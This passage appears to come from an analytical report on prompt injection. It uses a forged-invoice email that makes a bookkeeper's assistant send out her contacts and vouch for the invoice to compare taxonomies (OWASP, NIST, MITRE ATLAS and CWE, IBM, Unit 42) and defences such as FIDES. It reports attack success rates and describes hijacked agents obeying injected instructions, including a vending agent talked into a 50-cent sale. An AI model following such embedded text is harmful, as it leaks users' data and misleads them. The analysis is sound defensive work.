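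Jailbreaking shows why the separation is useful. According to MITRE, an attacker may jailbreak a model to get past its safeguards and obtain information, to use restricted tools, or to control other compromised systems through it. Because these are three different tactics, a security team that knew only that a jailbreak had happened would not know what to look for next.

insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, places prompt injection under Execution, the tactic of running the attacker's code. MITRE's description adds that an injection can also provide initial access to a system. In the invoice case, an analyst could break the attack down like this:

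1. The attacker emails the message to the bookkeeper, which is *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*. MITRE mentions both email and invoices as carriers.
2. The assistant reads the message and follows it, which is an indirect *LLM Prompt Injection*.
3. The assistant uses its email tool to send out the contacts. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers this and names sending an email as one variant. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, files it under the Exfiltration tactic.
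4. The assistant tells her that the invoice is genuine. The nearest technique is *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, in which a prompt alters parts of the answer, such as its links, citations or suggested actions, to make it look trustworthy.
5. If she pays, the loss counts as *Financial Harm*, a type of *External Harms*.

This is much more detailed than "privacy compromise". EchoLeak, for example, also compromised privacy, but the data left through an image in the answer, which ATLAS lists as a separate technique, *LLM Response Rendering*. The email also told Copilot not to name it as a source, which an analyst could record as manipulated citations.

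The false answer is harder to classify than the theft. *Trusted Output Components Manipulation* mainly covers how an attacker keeps the user's trust and avoids detection, whereas the lie about the invoice may be the whole purpose of the attack. An analyst could put the lie under *External Harms* instead, but might then record nothing if the user was misled and did not pay.

ATLAS also covers false text that contains no instruction. In *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an attacker writes a document for the system to retrieve, to influence the user who reads the answer. MITRE notes that attackers can combine such a document with an injection or use it alone. The forged panel of specialists in the medical study by Sakib and colleagues would fit here whether or not it counts as a command.

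MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if research suggests it works, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it. In the July 2026 data, direct injection is "realized" but indirect injection is only "demonstrated". The lower grade for indirect injection is consistent with the lack of confirmed victims for EchoLeak and the Grok leak. It is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's discovery that companies were planting recommendations in assistants' memories, unless MITRE doesn't count these as attacks.

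Some of the grades look out of date. MITRE rates *Extract LLM System Prompt* as "feasible", although people have been extracting system prompts since 2022. The closely related technique of discovering a system prompt has the higher grade "demonstrated". A high grade is therefore evidence that an attack happens, but a low one may mean only that nobody has updated the entry.

### The software weakness in MITRE's CWE list

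MITRE's other catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. Analysts attach CWE numbers to entries in vulnerability databases to record the underlying fault. *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November.

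In this entry, MITRE distinguishes the weakness from the attack. It lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term, but notes that the term refers to modifying prompts "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". MITRE also warns analysts that indirect injection, jailbreaking and accidentally inserted secrets may have a different root cause and need a different entry number.

The CWE entry lists possible consequences, including stolen data, altered data, unauthorised commands and false identities. MITRE calls them "entirely contextual", since the same fault might produce a racial slur in one product and let an attacker run code in another. A CWE number in a database record doesn't show which consequence occurred.

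Vulnerabilities with this CWE number can cause different harms. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue. A newer copy of the page includes a flaw in a set of Amazon tools for building agents, where an injection could bypass the step at which the user approves commands and let a stranger run them. Sorting the database by CWE number would group these two flaws together, and readers would have to check the summaries to tell the harms apart.

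MITRE also classifies the weakness as a kind of command injection, the family that includes SQL injection. In MITRE's example, a chatbot explains the difference between two weaknesses when a user enters their CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem to the second number. The developer can fix this by accepting only input formatted as a CWE number. An email has no such fixed format, so the invoice message would pass any comparable check. MITRE nevertheless rates cleaning up the input as highly effective, which is more optimistic than the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never have a proper fix.

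### IBM, Unit 42 and European rules

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* groups risks by where they arise, such as the training data, the input at the time of use, or the output. It lists prompt injection as an input risk, under robustness, and has a separate output risk for exposing personal information. PromptRiskDB links a record in the same prompt-injection category to 23 attack techniques and labels its cause as human and intentional. That label would exclude OWASP's example of the applicant who unknowingly triggers an employer's hidden instruction.

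Unit 42 sorts prompt attacks into four kinds of impact:

- goal hijacking, which makes the model do something other than its assigned task;
- guardrail bypass, which gets round its restrictions;
- information leakage;
- infrastructure attacks, which use the model to overload, damage or take over connected systems.

Unit 42's categories correspond roughly to NIST's integrity, misuse, privacy and availability, but the two bodies classify an agent that runs malicious code differently. Unit 42 would call this an infrastructure attack even if the service stayed available to everyone, while NIST discusses it as a danger of hijacked agents.

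The European standard EN 304 223 assigns security responsibilities rather than classifying attacks. ETSI, a European standards body, first published it in 2025 as a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, based on a UK government code of practice from January 2025. It names indirect prompt injection as one of the threats particular to AI, sets out 13 principles, and specifies whether developers, system operators or data custodians must carry them out.

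Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but a lawyer could treat the false assurance about the invoice as the result of an input designed to make the model err, and the stolen contacts as an attack on confidentiality. The article probably wouldn't apply to the bookkeeper's assistant, though, because an ordinary email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

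### The invoice case in seven schemes

The table gives the most natural label for each part of the case. The OWASP labels come from its 2026 list.

| Scheme | The hostile message | Contacts sent to a stranger | Forged invoice called genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Misinformation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | Privacy compromise | Integrity violation |
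| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security | Data privacy | Information integrity or confabulation |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt infiltration and indirect injection | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Manipulated trusted output, plus financial harm if she pays |
| MITRE CWE | CWE-1427 or another weakness | No separate label | No separate label |
| IBM | Prompt injection attack | Exposing personal information | No close match, possibly hallucination |
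| Unit 42 | No label among the four impacts | Information leakage | Goal hijacking |

An analyst can record both harms with OWASP's list, either NIST document, ATLAS or Unit 42's categories, but needs more than one label to do so. On a form that allows only one, the analyst would have to choose between the data theft and the false answer. CWE covers only the cause. IBM's atlas fits the data theft better than the false answer, because "hallucination" usually means that the model made a mistake, and this model followed the instructions in the message.

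Two competent analysts could still disagree in several places. Using the NIST taxonomy, one might label the stolen contacts only as a privacy compromise, while another might add an integrity violation because the attacker hijacked an agent and NIST discusses hijacking under integrity. Both labelings are consistent with NIST's text, but the analysts would report different numbers of integrity violations from the same incidents.

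The false assurance is harder to classify under AI 600-1. An analyst who sees only the assistant's answer would reasonably call it a confabulation, since it is false and confidently stated. An analyst who also reads the hostile message would probably reject that label, because NIST explains confabulation as a result of how models generate text. Information integrity is the obvious alternative, but NIST describes it largely in terms of public information and mass campaigns, and this was a false statement to a single bookkeeper. The classification may therefore depend on whether the surviving log includes the hostile message.

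MITRE ATLAS has a third type, "triggered" injection, for attacks that a user's action or a system event sets off. The bookkeeper asked for a summary, so the injection was indirect. If the assistant had processed each message as it arrived, the arrival would have set off the attack, making it a triggered injection. But her request for a summary is also a user's action, so an analyst could call the original case triggered too.

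CWE leaves the most room for dispute. One analyst might choose CWE-1427 because the assistant failed to separate the message from its instructions. Another might follow MITRE's warning about indirect injection and look for a different fault, such as the assistant's ability to send a whole address book to an unknown recipient without asking. The second analyst would then file the incident under a weakness unrelated to language models, and a search for CWE-1427 would miss it.

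### What each scheme is good for

NIST's taxonomy gives test designers a starting point for defining what the attacker can reach and what would count as success. For the bookkeeper's assistant, a tester would give the attacker control of one incoming message, then check separately whether the contacts left the account and whether the answer about the invoice changed. ATLAS is better for planning the steps between the message and those results. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has built scenarios for prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, using scripts that let a tester swap in different models.

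A shared vocabulary wouldn't make attack success rates from different tests comparable. Two laboratories could both report a 20% rate of "integrity violations" when one counted false summaries and the other counted hijacked agents.

Analysts already attach CWE numbers to public records, which helps with counting incidents, but many prompt injection flaws are probably missing from the count. GCVE listed only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in a copy from August 2026 or later, and Willison's list of data-theft attacks alone is almost as long. Some of the missing flaws probably have another CWE number. Others may have no record at all, since companies don't always register flaws they can repair themselves in an online service.

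NIST's taxonomy would work better on an incident form, with separate fields for the attacker's access and objectives. The form would have to allow several objectives per incident and count incidents separately from objectives. Otherwise, a hundred invoice cases would appear as 200 attacks, half on privacy and half on integrity. The form would also need a category for failures without an attacker, which AI 600-1 could supply.

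Lists of attacks are less useful for deciding who is responsible. CWE-1427 places the fault in how a product constructs its prompts, which suggests the developer is responsible. But if no way of constructing a prompt can fully prevent injection, it is more useful to ask who allowed the assistant to email strangers without confirmation. OWASP's Excessive Agency entry covers that decision but doesn't show whether the developer or the landscaping firm made it. ETSI's standard is more helpful because it assigns duties to roles, although a small firm that buys a ready-made assistant and changes its settings may hold more than one role.

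The people in the bookkeeper's contacts are easy to overlook because they did not use the assistant, but the stranger can now send them convincing messages in her name. MITRE's *External Harms* covers the organisation, its users and the general public, groups that describe these contacts only loosely. ETSI includes "affected entities", people an AI system affects even though they may never interact with it, and asks developers and operators to support them after an incident.

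If the GDPR applies, the firm has to report the theft of the contacts to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It also has to tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The false assurance about the invoice creates no such duty because it isn't a breach of personal data. The firm might therefore warn its contacts about the theft but never tell the real supplier that someone is forging its invoices.

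## Which defences reduce which harm

Defences against the hostile message sent to the bookkeeper can screen it before the model reads it, train the model to be less likely to follow it, or restrict what the assistant may read, do and send. Screening and training could prevent both the theft of her contacts and the false assurance about the invoice. Restrictions can stop the theft even if the model follows the message, but they do little to prevent the false assurance, because the assistant must still be able to answer her.

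A theft needs all four steps described earlier: the text enters the context, the model follows it, the system reads the data, and the data leaves. Blocking any one of them prevents the theft, and ordinary software can control the last two. A misleading answer takes fewer steps:

P(misled) = P(enter) × P(follow) × P(believe)

P(believe) is the probability that the user accepts the altered answer, and no permission setting controls it.

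### Screening text before the model acts on it

The simplest filter blocks phrases known from earlier attacks. David C of the NCSC warns against relying on this, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Other detectors are AI models that check whether a passage looks like an injection. An attack then has to get past both the detector and the main model. However, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues stress in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that such detectors aren't guaranteed to catch every attack.

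Safeguards also vary in quality. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

Screening text for instructions protects private data better than it protects answers and rankings. A detector can catch an order to forward contacts, call an invoice genuine or rank one firm first, but it is less useful against text that gives no orders. Stealing data usually takes an instruction, because the assistant has to do something its user didn't request, while someone who wants a false answer can supply a false claim. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, the invented panel of specialists got past defences that had stopped commands, and in GEO-Bench an AI judge missed most of the persuasive sales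 copy.

Developers can also mark outside text as data, for instance by enclosing it in tags. David C reports that Microsoft found this made injections harder. But this defence still relies on the model treating the marked text as data.

### Training models to resist

Developers train models on attacks to teach them to ignore injected instructions and still complete the user's task. OpenAI generates such attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) explains that OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for finding prompts that made other models violate higher-priority instructions, then trained GPT-5.6 on those prompts. One of GPT-Red's techniques succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

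GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It got Vendy to sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Vendy's job required setting prices and managing orders, so removing those powers would have made it useless. A minimum price enforced by ordinary software would have prevented the 50-cent sale.

Training can in principle reduce all three harms by making a model less likely to follow injected instructions. But the model may learn to refuse only familiar kinds of attack, as Ye and colleagues suspect. When ICML's organisers tested a harmless-looking hidden instruction on leading models, it worked on most of them.

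### Test results for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) give detailed results. System cards are reports developers publish about a model's safety. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. The Claude models used extended thinking, and the last three rows show their results without added safeguards.

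| Test | Conditions | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Average over attacks | Astra: 0.21% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% |
| Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's card | At least one success in 15 attempts | Astra: 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Gray Swan attacks, Anthropic's card | At least one success in 15 attempts | Opus 5: 2.0% | Opus 4.8: 5.5% |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Opus 4.8: 7.03%, 23 scenarios |
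| Operating a computer's screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 5: 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | Opus 4.8: 7.14%, 7 scenarios |
| Browsing | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 5: 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | Opus 4.8: 31.5%, 81 scenarios |

Both newer models resist these attacks better than the earlier ones. OpenAI and Anthropic used different selections of attacks from Gray Swan, a security-testing company, so the table does not show that Opus 5 resists them better than Astra. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's.

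A low success rate per attempt can also hide a serious weakness in particular scenarios. Only 0.56% of the coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, all the successes came from a single scenario. Anthropic's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are similarly uneven. Single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time. If 15 attempts each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Attacks on Sol probably almost never succeeded in some scenarios and succeeded much more often in others. An attacker who finds one of the weak scenarios will succeed much more often than the average rate suggests.

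Adaptive attacks, which researchers adjust to a particular defence, have defeated many published defences. Anthropic therefore warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence, and its last three tests used attackers or attacks prepared for the purpose. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker could optimise against the test scenarios and try hundreds of times, which a real attacker usually can't do. But the coding attacker was trained against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

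Adding safeguards reduced the rates further. With probes that inspect the results of tool calls, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 4 of the 40 coding scenarios. In the browsing test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, about 2% of such situations could still be vulnerable.

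A perfect score calls for caution because attacks may still succeed in a later test. VentureBeat reported that every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding test in February 2026. By July, some attacks succeeded against every Claude model listed in Anthropic's coding test, including the newer Opus 4.8. The July test was probably harder, so the change doesn't necessarily mean Opus 4.8 was weaker.

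Independent results are harder to find. Gray Swan is an outside company, but the developers chose which of its results to publish. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are older than Astra and Opus 5, so the leaderboard can't confirm the claims about those newer models.

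The tests also measure some harms better than others. According to OpenAI, the Gray Swan attacks try to make an agent take actions such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or making unauthorised payments. A low score is good evidence that a model will resist these attacks, but weaker evidence that it will resist an instruction to omit a drug's side effects from a summary, which involves no forbidden action.

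### Permissions, exits and human approval

Some defences work even if the model obeys the attacker. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving an assistant only the data and tools its task requires. TechRepublic recommends that application code also check every tool call against the current user's permissions. This check alone would not have protected the bookkeeper, because she is allowed to email her own contacts, but an assistant without access to her address book could not have sent it to anyone.

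David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to read the bookkeeper's contacts, so an assistant reading the stranger's email would lose access to them too. The rule does not prevent the false assurance, because anyone may write to the bookkeeper and claim that an invoice is genuine. The injection only makes the claim more convincing by putting it in her assistant's answer.

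Blocking the routes by which data can leave an application also helps more against theft than against biased or incorrect answers. If an application doesn't load images from outside addresses, an injection can't use an image to send data out, as the EchoLeak attack did. But the application still has to show the user an answer, and an injection can distort it. Monitoring also helps more against theft. David C advises developers to log tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls may reveal them early. A model can write a false summary without calling any tools, so these logs may not reveal it.

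Human approval can stop data theft if the person sees what data is about to be sent. A bookkeeper, for example, would probably refuse to send her whole address book to a stranger. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in a draft. Checking an email is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

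Approval is weaker still against deception, because the injection can mislead the person who approves. If the system asks the bookkeeper to confirm the £4,800 payment, she may agree because the assistant has just told her the invoice is genuine.

OpenAI measured what happens when its models have instructions to ask for confirmation before certain actions. The tests used ambiguous tasks instead of injected text, so they show only what confirmation does about a model's own mistakes:

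| Model | Outcome | Without confirmation policy | With confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Data sent out | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy did much more to prevent unauthorised payments than leaks, and for Astra it did not reduce leaks at all. A model can easily recognise that a payment needs approval, but it may not detect private data in a message. The policy also lets the model decide when to ask for approval, so an injection might stop it from asking. Software that blocks every payment until someone approves it doesn't have this weakness.

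### Tracking where data came from

Restricting permissions can make an assistant useless, as when an email assistant can neither read nor send mail. A more selective approach lets the assistant do both but controls which data can influence which action. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

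CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on this idea. The privileged model writes a short program for the user's task, and the program calls tools and passes untrusted text to quarantined models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which develops the same idea and shows both its strength and its drawback.

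FIDES attaches two labels to data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. The labels carry over when the system combines data. Anything that depends partly on untrusted text counts as untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read the result:

{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Two rules decide whether a tool call goes ahead. The integrity rule allows an action with consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the choice of action or its details. The confidentiality rule allows the system to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Ordinary software applies both rules, so an attacker can't get around them by writing a persuasive email.

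Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants it sent to her manager:

1. The planning model reads her request and calls the email tool.
2. FIDES stores the text of the emails in variables. The planning model sees only the variables' names.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise the contents, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
4. The planning model sends that variable to the manager. FIDES fills in the text without showing it to the planning model.

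A hostile instruction in one of the emails reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the address book or choose another recipient. This plan needs a slightly relaxed integrity rule that allows untrusted text in the message but requires the recipient to come from trusted data.

#### Results and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in the banking study described earlier. AgentDojo had 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals, covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent. FIDES still allowed 21 with its rules switched off, because the planning model could open untrusted variables. No attacks succeeded when the rules were on.

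Security cost a large share of the agent's usefulness. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

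Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than that of a basic agent under the same kind of rules. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES may find it more relevant to compare it with the unprotected agent, whose rate was 34 points higher than FIDES's. A stronger model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 made better use of the variables.

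A better model can't recover every lost task. Some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. The agent could do such a task safely only if someone had already established that the file was trustworthy.

The guarantee depends on the labels being right. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, but a company could not do this without knowing which fields attackers would target. Even if the rules stop the data itself from leaving, an observer might infer some information from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

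The most important limit is that the researchers excluded some kinds of case throughout the tests, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. AgentDojo's own checker recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers reclassified them. They also acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. In the bookkeeper's case, her manager could receive a summary that calls the forged invoice genuine even if FIDES worked as intended.

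*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also focuses on one kind of harm, the information an agent leaks, and distinguishes this from the aim of defences that protect an agent's actions. Neither aim covers whether the agent's answer is true.

### What other designs leave open

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to design an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions. Each gives up some flexibility, and several leave the attacker some influence over the content:

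| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result | Falsify the result for its own document |
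| Dual LLM | A model without tools handles untrusted text | Tamper with any text that model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the system reads outside data | Change the content the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply, if it is in the retrieved data |

Map-reduce is the most useful of these defences against biased comparisons. In the earlier example, Cedar's brochure made a model swap the weights of reliability and speed when it compared three lift-maintenance firms. With map-reduce, a separate model would read each brochure and return three marks, and ordinary software would apply the housing association's weights. Cedar's text could no longer change the weights or lower the marks of Alder and Birch.

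But Cedar could still improve its own marks. If its brochure persuaded the model to raise its reliability from 5 to 10, its total would be:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.1

Cedar would beat Alder's 7.5 by a wider margin than it did after the weights were swapped. The design does make the manipulation easier to find, because staff can compare one suspicious mark with Cedar's maintenance record.

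Restricting a quarantined model's output has a similar limit. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer from the model as safe enough to act on, because one bit can't carry new instructions. But an injection can still change the answer, for example by making the model say that a forged invoice is genuine.

### A summariser with nothing to steal

A program might summarise one public web page at a time, with no tools, memory or private data, and display plain text without links or images. Hostile text in the page can still make the summary false, but it can't expose private information, because the program has none and has no way to send any.

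Software can protect secrets without understanding them by checking a label, such as a list of permitted readers, and refusing to send the data to anyone else. No such label shows whether a summary of a page is true, so a program would have to understand both the page and the summary to check it. If the program used a language model to do this, the attacker's text could mislead that model too. The software also can't keep untrusted text out of the answer, because the user asked for a summary of that text.

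#### Checking the source

The most direct remedy is to compare the answer with its source. This would have exposed the false praise in The Guardian's camera test, but it fails when the source is forged. The check then has to rely on something the attacker didn't write. Rereading the supplier's email won't help the bookkeeper, but phoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice probably will.

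The evidence for automatic checks is mixed. A second copy of the model didn't help with the cancer images, but the models that Sakib and colleagues tested usually rejected the misleading text when asked about it directly. A separate check might therefore catch some errors, but a hospital would first have to find the suspect passage, which the researchers had already identified.

FIDES labels its final answer as well as its data, so an application could also warn users to check any answer that depends on an email from outside the company. But the warning would appear on most summaries of incoming mail, so people might soon stop reading it.

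#### Comparing several sources

Reading more pages helps only if instructions in one page can't make the model ignore the others. Map-reduce prevents this by processing each page separately. In one version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, ordinary software then combines the results using a method that tolerates some altered inputs. For example, if five models each read one page and software takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, an attacker must control three pages to guarantee the outcome.

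Taking the majority answer from several web pages works only if most of the pages are right. Someone promoting a supplement can publish many websites, and honest sites may copy the same mistake from each other. Using several models doesn't add independent sources if they all read the same altered record, as the clinical teams did in the study by Sakib and colleagues.

Rerunning a ranking without one of the documents can also reveal interference. Cedar's injection swapped the weights, which moved Birch above Alder. If the housing association removed Cedar's brochure and reran the comparison, Alder would again rank above Birch. One firm's withdrawal should not change the order of the other two, so the change would be a reason to read Cedar's brochure closely. Chance variation in the model's answers could cause the same change, so the association should repeat the test. The test would also miss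 an injection that only raised Cedar's own marks.

#### Human review

Review by a person with independent knowledge is probably the best protection against a false answer, but none of the medical and search experiments described earlier measured its effect. Checking a summary also requires reading its sources, which takes up the time the summary is meant to save.

Reviewers could concentrate on answers that lead to large or irreversible decisions. They would then catch a forged invoice more reliably than a small bias repeated across thousands of product recommendations, because no single recommendation seems worth checking.

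### Assuming that some injections will succeed

The NCSC and OWASP both advise developers to plan for defences to fail. David C of the NCSC describes prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and tells buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" it. OWASP's 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, aims to ensure that "nothing important breaks" when an attack on the model succeeds. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI also thinks such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved.

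This advice still applies despite the much lower success rates of 2026. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of companies, so even a rate of 0.2% could produce victims. David C also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

Restricting what a model can access arguably protects better against data theft than against deception. A developer can keep an address book safe, even if the model is fooled, by denying the model access to it. But users of a medical chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants rely on the model's answer, and restricting access doesn't correct that answer once the model has been fooled.

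The objection is right about the answer, but a false answer often does harm only when someone acts on it, and an organisation can control that step. If the bookkeeper's firm requires a second person to confirm any new bank details by phone, it can keep its £4,800 even if she believes the assistant. An employer can limit the damage from a doctored CV by having someone interview the candidate and read a sample of the rejected applications. These ordinary controls against fraud and error work whether the false statement came from an injection, a hallucination or a dishonest supplier.

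Requiring human approval and restricting a chatbot's tools don't help when the person who reads the answer acts on it alone. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about nausea in pregnancy has no one else to approve the answer, and the developer can't take back a dangerous recommendation by restricting the chatbot's tools. For such cases, David C suggests only a last resort: if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
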